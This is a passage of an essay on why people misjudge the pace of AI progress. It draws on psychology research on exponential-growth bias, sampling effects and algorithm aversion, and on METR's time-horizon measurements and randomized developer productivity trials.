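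Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. After 20 months it has doubled five times and reached 32 hours. A person with θ = 0.2 counts only four of the five doublings and expects 16 hours. Someone who assumes the horizon will keep gaining one hour every four months, as it did in the first four, expects 6 hours.

A later model describes this last person more naturally. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, imagine that a person lets only a share α of the interest compound and adds up the rest like simple interest. (Their α has nothing to do with Wagenaar and Sagaria's.) For one unit and a steady interest rate, the expected value after t periods is

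(1+αi)^t + (1−α)it

An α of 1 means a person compounds correctly, and an α of 0 means they treat growth as a straight line. Levy and Tasoff measured α in a representative sample of Americans, who answered ten questions about investments, were paid for accuracy, and could use calculators or ask friends. The median α was 0.6. About a third of the sample had an α of 0, and 96% underestimated compound growth at least a little. α did not vary with age or education.

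| Months | True horizon | θ = 0.2 | α = 0.6 (median American) | Adds one hour each time (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 4 | 2 h | 1.7 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 8 | 4 h | 3.0 h | 3.4 h | 3 h |
| 12 | 8 h | 5.3 h | 5.3 h | 4 h |
| 16 | 16 h | 9.2 h | 8.2 h | 5 h |
| 20 | 32 h | 16 h | 12.5 h | 6 h |

The two formulas differ over the first four months. Under Stango and Zinman's, people underestimate growth immediately, but three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample got a single period exactly right, which supports the second formula. After that, the formulas differ little in practice. The errors look modest for most of a year and then become very large.

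The person with θ = 0.2 expects the 32-hour horizon at month 25, five months late. The person who adds an hour each time expects it after 124 months, more than ten years. The example is close to METR's measurements since March 2025.

In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the error also depends on how someone describes the growth. Doubling every four months is the same as growing by about 19% a month. A person who ignores compounding expects one hour to grow to 4.8 hours after 20 months if they hear the monthly rate, and to 6 hours if they hear the doubling time. The monthly rate produces the lower estimate because it compounds more often.

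### Reading the trend off a chart

Most people see AI trends in charts, which they can also misread. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots by pointing to the next value or giving a number. People extended straight-line trends accurately, but with both methods they underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. Their errors are consistent with people sometimes mistaking a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which bends upwards but is much less steep later on. In the worked example, someone who fitted a quadratic to the first three values (1, 2 and 4 hours) would expect 7, 11 and then 16 hours at month 20, instead of 32. People made smaller errors when they saw a smooth curve instead of scattered points, and when they knew more mathematics. METR's chart uses noisy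 scattered points, the format that led to larger errors, and has wide error bars.

Ciccione and colleagues also found less bias when the vertical axis was logarithmic. On such an axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 to 10 takes up as much space as 10 to 100, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of pandemic charts with 122 participants, similarly found that people underestimated growth most when the axis was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, while their predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct.

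Another pandemic study found nearly the opposite. Ryan and Evers (2021) showed people the real count of coronavirus cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland, on either linear or logarithmic axes, and asked them to predict the number one, three, five and ten days later. People generally predicted too little growth from both. Those who saw logarithmic axes made less accurate predictions, thought the virus less dangerous and were less inclined to support measures against it. The studies may conflict partly because the growth rate of the real counts was changing, so extending a straight line gave the wrong answer. A reader can also extend a logarithmic chart correctly without grasping what the line's height means, and so feel that a steady line describes a calm situation.

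METR's time-horizon chart circulates with both logarithmic and linear axes, and each can mislead. On the logarithmic version, the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours is a little longer than the rise from 3.5 minutes to 1 hour, so a casual reader sees uneventful progress. On a linear version that tops out at 27 hours, GPT-4 sits at 0.2% of the chart's height, and everything up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 lies in the bottom 4%. The line appears to lie flat for years and then take off, partly because of where the chart stops. On a chart drawn in early 2025, with 1 hour at the top, the bend would have appeared in 2024. The bend in a linear chart is therefore a poor guide to when a breakthrough happened, because its position depends mostly on when the chart was drawn.

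### Correcting the error, and for how long

Early attempts to teach people out of the bias mostly failed. Levy and Tasoff's graphical explanation had no effect, although their participants could also use calculators. The best evidence that correction can work comes from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), which reports three online studies of Americans conducted in March 2020.

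In one experiment, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that the number of patients was in fact doubling every three days. They then guessed the case numbers for the past week, and their guesses curved upwards more than those of people who had not read the warning, though still not enough. The other experiment, about the future, is very similar to the AI example. Participants were told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number after 15 days. That is five doublings, or 32 times the current number. Half the participants gave only a final figure. The rest first wrote down four intermediate figures, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher. Both groups knew the doubling time, so the people who guessed directly had failed to use it.

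How growth is described also affects how badly people misjudge it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, questioned 227 university students outside the sciences and engineering, also in March 2020. The bias was much smaller among students given doubling times than among those given growth rates. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, similarly recommends thinking in doublings. If cases have gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 sounds remote but is only three more doublings away. METR already reports a doubling time, which is about the best measure it could choose.

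People still misjudge exponential growth when they are given doubling times instead of growth rates. In a related experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, students estimated total cases under fast and slow growth. They also estimated how many cases slower growth would avoid, which should equal the difference between the two totals. Among students asked about avoided cases first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own totals. People thus tend to underestimate the effect of a change in growth speed, even by their own estimates. A reader who hears that METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four is likely to consider the change minor. Yet over 20 months, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months,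 and to about 47 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

How long a correction lasts is unknown. Lammers and colleagues report no follow-up, so their results apply to people who had just read the warning or written down the steps. They also suspect that the timing helped, because in March 2020 the news was full of a growing threat. They cite earlier work on Israelis who had lived through very high inflation, which suggests that such experience makes people more receptive to instruction. Levy and Tasoff found that age and education made no difference, which suggests that ordinary experience is not enough. People are also poor judges of whether they need help. Research cited by Lammers and colleagues found that those who most consistently assume linear growth are especially confident in their forecasts. A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by counting the doublings for each forecast,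 which takes a minute and requires no lasting change of intuition.

### When flattening a trend is sensible

Underestimating exponential growth may be part of a broader habit. When people forecast by judgment, they tend to guess below the trend if a series is rising and above it if the series is falling. Ian Eggleton described this in *Intuitive Time-Series Extrapolation* (1982), and later authors call it trend damping. However, Ciccione and colleagues found that people extended straight lines with very little bias.

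In *Trend Damping* (2013), Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers compared three explanations for why people forecast below a trend line. People might start from the last value and adjust too little, drift towards the average of the series they had seen earlier in the experiment, or have learned from life that trends usually weaken. Harvey and Reimers found that people sometimes forecast above the line when the trend was shallow or already slowing, which too small an adjustment can't explain. Both patterns also appeared in people who saw only a single series, which rules out the influence of earlier ones and leaves learning from life as the remaining explanation.

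Damping, or expecting exponential growth to slow, may be reasonable. Epidemics run out of people to infect and ponds fill up. Schonger and Sele note that exponential growth in nature happens under some limit, so a curve that levels off may fit the long run better. In the classic experiments, however, Timmers and Wagenaar's students had to assume that nothing would stop the trend, and the Leiden students had to assume that it "goes on uninhibited". Some of them may have predicted growth with realistic limits instead.

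The expectation that growth will slow can explain some of the underestimate, but not its size. To expect 400 from the series that ends in 148, a person must think the index will slow from 172% growth a year to 22%, and real trends seldom slow that sharply without a cause. This explanation fits savings even less well, because nobody expects a bank to stop compounding halfway. Yet a third of Levy and Tasoff's sample ignored compounding altogether, even though they were paid for correct answers. Some of the underestimate is therefore bad arithmetic.

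For AI, the two errors call for different responses. Someone might predict that the time horizon will grow from one hour to only 6 hours in 20 months. If their reason is that it has been gaining an hour every four months, they have made a mistake that simple arithmetic can correct. If they expect companies to run short of computing power, they have made a forecast, and the right reply is to argue about computing power. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to ask what the horizon would be after 20 months if it kept doubling every four. Anyone who answers 32 hours but doubts that the doubling will continue is not showing exponential-growth bias on this question.

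### "Exponential blindness" as an explanation of doubts about AI

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made the best-known argument of this kind in his post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared the public discussion of AI with the first weeks of the pandemic, when commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though the numbers already pointed to one. In his view, people see models make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the work well, even though models could hardly do it at all not long ago. He extended METR's trend and expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has made a similar argument, and "exponential blindness" has become a common name for the alleged mistake.

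These arguments include no measurement of the bias in actual people. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was over eight hours, so extending the trend worked well, at least for that measure. But a correct forecast does not show why other people disagreed with it. Some of them doubted that you can learn much about ordinary jobs from a time horizon on tidy programming tasks, an objection that METR largely shares. In the pandemic, epidemiologists knew that cases were doubling because each patient infected several others, and they could say roughly when that would stop. Nobody has an equally firm explanation of why time horizons double, which weakens the comparison.

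No study so far appears to have measured exponential-growth bias in judgments about AI. Researchers could easily run one by showing people METR's figures up to some date, varying the axis scale and the wording, and comparing their predictions with what followed. For now, the case that the bias affects judgments about AI rests on experiments about pollution, money and disease, and on how well the bias fits what AI users have reported.

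Forecasters of AI have mostly expected too little progress. This is weaker evidence that people misjudge exponential growth than it looks, because the most careful forecasters think in doublings. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 accounted for compounding but were still too low because the growth rate had risen.

This bias also explains complaints of a stall less well than it first appears to. Someone who underestimates growth expects a modest next model and should be pleasantly surprised by the real one. The reviewers of GPT-5 expected more than they got, and a bias that lowers expectations can't produce that disappointment. It explains much better the reaction of someone who saw an unreliable tool in 2024, assumed it would stay much the same for years, and was astonished in 2026.

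One version of the bias affects memory and could make AI progress feel slow. In Lammers and colleagues' first study, people recalled coronavirus case numbers for the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the increase by 46%. AI users who make the same error would remember last year's model as better than it was, underrate the current one, and see little improvement between them. This is plausible, and it would apply even to people who never make forecasts. But the participants were recalling a number that the news reported every day, while AI users see whether a model did the job, not its time horizon. It is unclear whether a bias about growing numbers applies to impressions formed that way.

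Sudden jumps in users' impressions are the hardest for this bias to explain. In the worked example, the person who adds an hour every four months falls short by one hour at month 8, then by 4, 11 and 26 hours at months 12, 16 and 20. The error grows at every step, without a sudden jump. Somebody who had ignored AI for two years could notice the whole gap at once, but Andrej Karpathy was watching closely. Between his sceptical interview in October 2025 and his reversal the following February, the time horizon roughly doubled, as it had in the preceding few months without changing his mind. If this bias were the only cause, he should have kept underestimating progress by a growing margin. A reversal like his also requires an abrupt change, either in the models or in the point at which their work becomes good enough to use.

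## What daily use reveals about a model and what it hides

AI users see individual results, such as whether a model fixed a bug or left an important paragraph out of a summary, rather than time horizons. Over a few weeks, these results form their opinion of the model. That opinion is effectively an estimate from a small sample, which the user picked and probably didn't tally. Psychologists have studied how such samples mislead people, and some of the errors can make steady progress look like a stall or a leap.

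### What a small sample leaves out

People can learn how often something happens by reading its frequency, as on a medicine leaflet, or from repeated experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether people make the same choices either way in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They offered gambles to 100 students at the Technion. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for money.

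| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points | 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points | 25% chance of 3 points | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered, whether it was a loss or a big win. Psychologists call the difference between such choices and those based on descriptions the description-experience gap. It arises largely because people stop sampling early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, and 18 of the 25 students who sampled the 10% gamble never saw the 32-point win. Recent results also counted for more. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

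*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other certain, and on one of the two measures it nearly vanished when both were risky. Giving a job to AI instead of doing it yourself is roughly a choice between a risky option and a certain one, so the 20-point figure is probably the better guide here. The median sample was 20 draws, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never appeared in the sample.

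Psychologists disagree about whether people also underweight rare events that they have seen. Wulff and colleagues found that some of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience remained after they had nearly eliminated sampling error. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. The dispute matters little for AI users, because they can't give weight to a failure they haven't encountered.

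If a model makes a serious mistake on one task in 20, 36% of users will not have seen one after 20 tasks each. Twenty tasks without a serious mistake rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If a model succeeds at some hard kind of job one time in ten, 48% of users will not have seen it succeed after seven attempts each, and many of them will say that it can't do the job.

People tend to give a rare event more weight when they read about it than when they rely on their own experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents who have just read that figure may worry more than a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children and never seen a seizure. A manager who has read about an agent deleting a customer's files and a programmer who has run agents for months without trouble may disagree for the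 same reason, and neither has a good estimate of the failure rate.

### Why early failures stick

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a bias that can arise without any mistake in reasoning. People repeat what worked and drop what didn't, so they keep using something they overrate and find out they were wrong, but they stop using something they underrate and never find out. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that the bias is especially strong against options that are risky or new, and AI models are both.

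If a model completes a certain kind of task 30% of the time, the probability that it fails three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If 1,000 people try it and each gives up when the first three attempts fail, about 343 will conclude that the success rate is zero. The other 657 carry on and eventually learn that it is 30%. Even though everyone counted correctly, the group's average estimate is about 20%.

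People don't have to give up entirely for this to happen. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when a bad start only makes them try less often. In his example, the true average result is zero. A person tries something twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average, but only once more if they were bad. The average that this person can expect to end up with is

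−σ√n (g − b) / (√(2π) (n + g)(n + b))

where σ is the spread of the results, n is the number of first tries, and g and b are the numbers of later tries after a good start and a bad start. With n = 2, g = 10, b = 1 and σ = 1, this comes to −0.14, and 59% of people finish below the true value. Ten later tries dilute a lucky start, while a single one barely dilutes an unlucky start. The bias grows with σ, so it is worst for a tool that is brilliant on some tasks and useless on others. Even people who update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule mostly end up too pessimistic, although they are right on average.

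The error grows as AI models improve. A year of growth at the current pace METR measures would raise the success rate on this kind of task from 30% to 81% under METR's formula with k = 1, or to 59% if the curve is as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's. Someone who left after three failures would still believe the rate was zero. If they tried three more tasks, the chance of failing all three again would be under 1% on the steeper curve and about 7% on the flatter one. They would see a year of gains at once and might well describe it as a sudden leap.

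Andrej Karpathy's reversal may come partly from a change in how he used agents, and not only from changes in the models. In October 2025 he used agents only for certain kinds of code, so he saw little of what they could do elsewhere. By the following March he had stopped writing code himself, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). His later judgment deserves more weight because it probably rests on a much larger and more varied sample.

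The effect is probably weaker for AI than for restaurants or colleagues, because the publicity around each new model prompts people to try again. Denrell and March also found that people who learn slowly or remember poorly are less prone to the effect, though they stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Tasks that can't show the difference

Even someone who tries every model fairly may be using tasks that don't reveal an improvement. The table below uses METR's formula, with k set to 1, for two models with time horizons of one hour and three hours. At the current pace, such models would be about six months apart.

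| Length of the user's usual task | Success rate, older model | Success rate, newer model | Tasks per model needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 97% | about 310 |
| 2 hours | 33% | 60% | about 50 |
| 40 hours | 2% | 7% | about 340 |

The user with five-minute tasks could report that nothing has changed, because the older model already did nearly all of them. The user with week-long projects could report the same, because both models fail at them repeatedly. The user with two-hour tasks would report a breakthrough.

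The last column comes from a standard calculation. If the success rates are p1 and p2, the number of tasks needed for each model is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

If one model succeeds on 90% of tasks and another on 95%, a tester needs to try about 430 tasks with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when the models are equally good. Someone who gives AI five tasks each workday would need about four months per model, and by then the developer would probably have released another. With only 20 tasks on each, there is a 39% chance that the better model shows no advantage, including a 17% chance that it looks worse. A tester can usually manage with fewer tasks by giving both models the same ones, because a hard batch then affects both.

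A difference that no user can notice may still be worth a lot. If a model's success rate on a type of task rises from 90% to 95%, it fails half as often, and a firm that runs 10,000 of these tasks a month has 500 fewer failures. The firm can easily measure this if it keeps records, even if all its employees say the new model is much like the old one.

Users also change their tasks as models improve, which can hide progress completely. In METR's formula, the success rate depends only on the length of the task relative to the model's time horizon, so a person who doubles the length of their tasks each time the horizon doubles will see the same failure rate. Someone who went from one-hour tasks in March 2025 to 27-hour tasks in November 2026 would have seen the best public models fail about half the time at both dates. They might complain that AI is as unreliable as ever, even though the models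 were completing much longer tasks.

### What people expect of a machine

Exponential-growth bias could not explain why GPT-5 disappointed people, because it lowers expectations. Research on how people react to a machine's mistakes does better.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course, based on the students' application data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. The model was much more accurate. Its forecasts of the students' success had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, against 0.16 for people's. But participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so seen its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make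 forecasts. The model did better for 610 of them (83%), yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one, although the human's errors were larger.

One cause may be that people expect too much. In another task, the model had to rank the 50 American states by airline passengers. People who had not seen it perform expected it to place 30.4 states exactly right, but it placed only 6.0. They were just as unrealistic about human forecasters, expecting 16.7 correct when the actual figure was 2.2, but they forgave humans more readily.

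Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise their guess. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Researchers asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected people to prefer human advice. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts used algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

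The two findings are consistent. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no mistakes, also chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to start out trusting a machine and lose that trust quickly when it errs. A new AI model that makes an elementary mistake in its first hour of use, after months of publicity, can get a worse reputation than its average performance deserves.

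How far this carries over to chatbots is uncertain. Participants in the 2015 studies had to accept or reject the algorithm's forecasts without changing them. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. A chatbot user can edit an answer or ask again, so one error probably reduces trust less. Trust is also only one factor in whether people give a chatbot real work.

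Expectations also rise with use. Psychologists call the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation. By autumn, a model that astonished someone in spring is just the standard for judging the next one. A related idea is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. For many sensations it is roughly a constant fraction of the starting level, so someone holding a heavy weight needs a larger addition to notice a change than someone holding a light one. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 14% in three weeks and about threefold in six months. Suppose a user notices only increases of 50% or more. Someone who changes models every three weeks and compares each with the last would never notice progress, while someone who changes every six months would notice it each time. The 50% threshold is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured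 the real one for AI models.

### Mistaking something else for the model's ability

People often judge an answer by how it looks. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans from language models. For each question, participants saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help more. The software then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they got the answer and how long they took. The plan most people preferred was more helpful on 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, barely better than chance. Participants also did about equally well whether they got the plan they had picked or the one they had rejected. They tended to prefer shorter plans, although length made no difference to how well a maths plan worked.

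These participants chose before trying either plan, so the result is evidence against first impressions, not against the judgment of someone who has used a tool for months. But first impressions also drive some benchmarks. On the popular leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers side by side and vote for one. A rise on such a leaderboard measures a trend in what people like, which may differ from what helps them.

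Response time and personal taste also affect users' impressions of a model. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people considered answers more thoughtful when they arrived after 9 to 20 seconds than after 2 seconds. Reasoning models usually take longer to answer, so part of their reputation for depth could come from the wait. *Personality Matters* (2025) found that people rated GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 almost equally on average, but the personality type it calls Rationals strongly preferred GPT-4, while Idealists favoured Claude 3.5. Two colleagues may therefore disagree about which model is better simply because they have different temperaments.

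Many people have never used a leading model. In a passage that Willison reposted in February 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that at least 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay. In April, The Decoder reported Karpathy's view that people who knew only outdated models were talking past professionals who used the latest ones in coding tools. People can also misjudge a model by its interface. Willison noted that people expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest, but ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker GPT-4o-era model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024.

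The software around a model can also change while the model stays the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its own software:

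- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten long waits.
- On 26 March it tried to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software then cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it told the model to write less. A wider set of tests later included one on which this instruction lowered performance by 3%.

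Programmers who used the same models directly, without this software, saw no change. The users were right that their tool had got worse, but the model had not, so a benchmark that tested the model directly would have shown no decline. When Anthropic published its findings, Willison observed that the complaints had come from real problems.

### What hands-on use catches

Customers noticed problems with Claude Code that Anthropic's own tests and its staff's daily use at first failed to reproduce. They could hardly have done so by counting successes. If the 3% drop meant a fall from 90% to 87%, a single user would have needed about 1,770 tasks before it and as many after it to be reasonably sure of detecting it. But anyone can see in an afternoon that a tool has forgotten why it made its last edit. Users can spot a new kind of failure even though they are poor at estimating rates. Anthropic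 at first had trouble telling the complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it credited the people who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repairs possible.

A benchmark measures only what its scoring rule covers. Code can pass every test and still duplicate existing code, ignore the team's conventions, or make the next change harder, and the programmer who maintains it will notice. Such problems are probably one reason METR found lower success rates when people judged an agent's whole output. Real work also depends on things nobody wrote down, such as which customer complained last time.

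Some faults appear only when someone acts on an answer. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts that used their least helpful plans. Most of the failures happened at correct steps that the person or agent carried out badly. One trivia plan called for a single search to find the country where a particular team's sport originated. Another split the job into two smaller searches. Both plans would have passed a check for correct reasoning, but when a user tried the first, the search tool led to an irrelevant page, while everyone who used the second got the answer.

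People also learn where a model's ability stops by using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners used language models to help with laboratory tasks, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. They got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with molecular cloning, for which the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents. Participants' views of the models' usefulness shifted during the study. A comparison group that used only the internet reported similar frustration and effort, so the researchers attributed the shift to the models' failure to meet practical needs rather than to the difficulty of the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

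A single success can also show that a model is able to do a task at least sometimes, such as a project that would take a skilled programmer a month. A single failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the cause could be a vague request, an old model or a bug in the surrounding software. Reports of surprising successes, such as Max Woolf's, are therefore better evidence of what models can do than reports of surprising failures, provided that someone checked the work. Neither kind of report is good evidence of how often a model succeeds.

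### Questions for someone who reports an impression

Most of these errors leave traces that a listener can ask about.

- Which model was it, on a free or paid plan, with how much reasoning, and in which software? "ChatGPT" could mean a model two years behind the best.
- How many tasks did you give it, and how many failed? "It never fails" after 20 tasks is consistent with one failure in eight.
- When did you last retry something that an earlier model couldn't do? If the answer is a year ago, the opinion is about last year's models.
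- Are you giving it the same tasks as a year ago? If the tasks have become much longer and the failure rate is the same, the models have improved a great deal. If the old model already handled them all, the impression says nothing about progress.
- What did you expect, and what were you using before? Someone who switched from a rival released a month earlier should have noticed little.
- Did you use the result or only read it?
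- Can you show me an example? A failure that others can reproduce is worth more than any rating.
- If it saved you time, did you measure how much? People's own estimates of time saved are often wrong, so a record is much better.

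## Checking felt speed against measured speed

Someone who says that AI saved them two hours is comparing the time a job took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI, and nothing that happens afterwards will correct a wrong guess. Researchers can measure the difference by randomly choosing which tasks people may do with AI and comparing the times. METR did this with experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers believed that AI had made them faster, but it had apparently made them slower.

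### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Earlier experiments mostly found gains from AI. One measured a 56% speedup among programmers who built a simple web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of the code in the models' training data. Others found that programmers using AI in their normal work produced 14% to 51% more lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI can write longer code than a task needs and people can split one change into several.

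In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed the real work of 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The average developer had worked on their project for five years, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, noted how long each task took, and earned $150 an hour.

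They finished 136 tasks on which they could use AI and 110 on which they could not.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |

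A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 19% increase is adjusted because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 34%.

The interval comes close to zero, so the slowdown is not very certain. It is much clearer that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because their estimate of a 20% saving would be off by 22 percentage points even if AI added only 2% to their time.

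The developers logged the time for each task themselves after finishing it, and these figures contradicted their impression of how AI affected their speed. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longer were reasonable, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which can't be measured from a single task.

### Why the developers didn't notice

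Domenic Denicola took part with jsdom, a project to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. He is its only active maintainer. On domenic.me he describes his 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. For one of those, he asked an agent to write many similar tests, and it kept ignoring conventions that it could have copied from neighbouring files. He corrected it and refined his instructions until it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong in some bizarre way and he had to start a new session. He had expected the task to take one hour, and it took 4 hours 20 minutes. On the tasks without AI, he coded without distractions in a codebase he knew well.

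He still enjoyed the AI tasks more, because getting the agent to do everything became a game and was more fun than writing near-identical code by hand. "But I don't think it was faster," he concluded. He also wondered whether METR had been unlucky with his tasks, then noticed that he had misjudged times in both directions and in both groups of tasks. For example, a bug fix he did by hand took 6 minutes instead of the 20 he expected.

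The screen recordings fit his account. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in segments of about ten seconds. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers (4% of their time), checking and cleaning up the AI's output (9%), and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Typing and searching less may well make the work feel shorter, though the evidence was unclear on whether the developers were trading speed for ease.

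The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and so used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge. With 16 people, the researchers couldn't determine how much each cause contributed, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

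Critics objected that the developers were inexperienced with the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Denicola also doubts the criticism, because he found agents easy to learn and thought the short training was enough. But he concedes that he never customised his tools, because the effort wouldn't have paid off over nine tasks. Somebody who used them all day might have customised them and got more out of them, which 50 hours of data can't rule out.

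A better objection is that the people and projects in the trial may not be representative. Maintainers with five years' experience of a mature codebase that has strict style and testing rules are about the hardest people for an AI tool to help. Heavy users of AI may also have been less willing to take part. The researchers warned against generalising from their result and thought it was compatible with large speedups on small new projects. The trial does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, although people often cite it that way.

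### A repeat that some developers avoided

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). It used much the same method, but with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had been in the early-2025 trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Effect of AI on the time a task takes | 95% confidence interval |
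|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than these figures indicate, but considers its data unreliable because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those not observed.

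A growing number of developers refused to take part in METR's study because it meant doing half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

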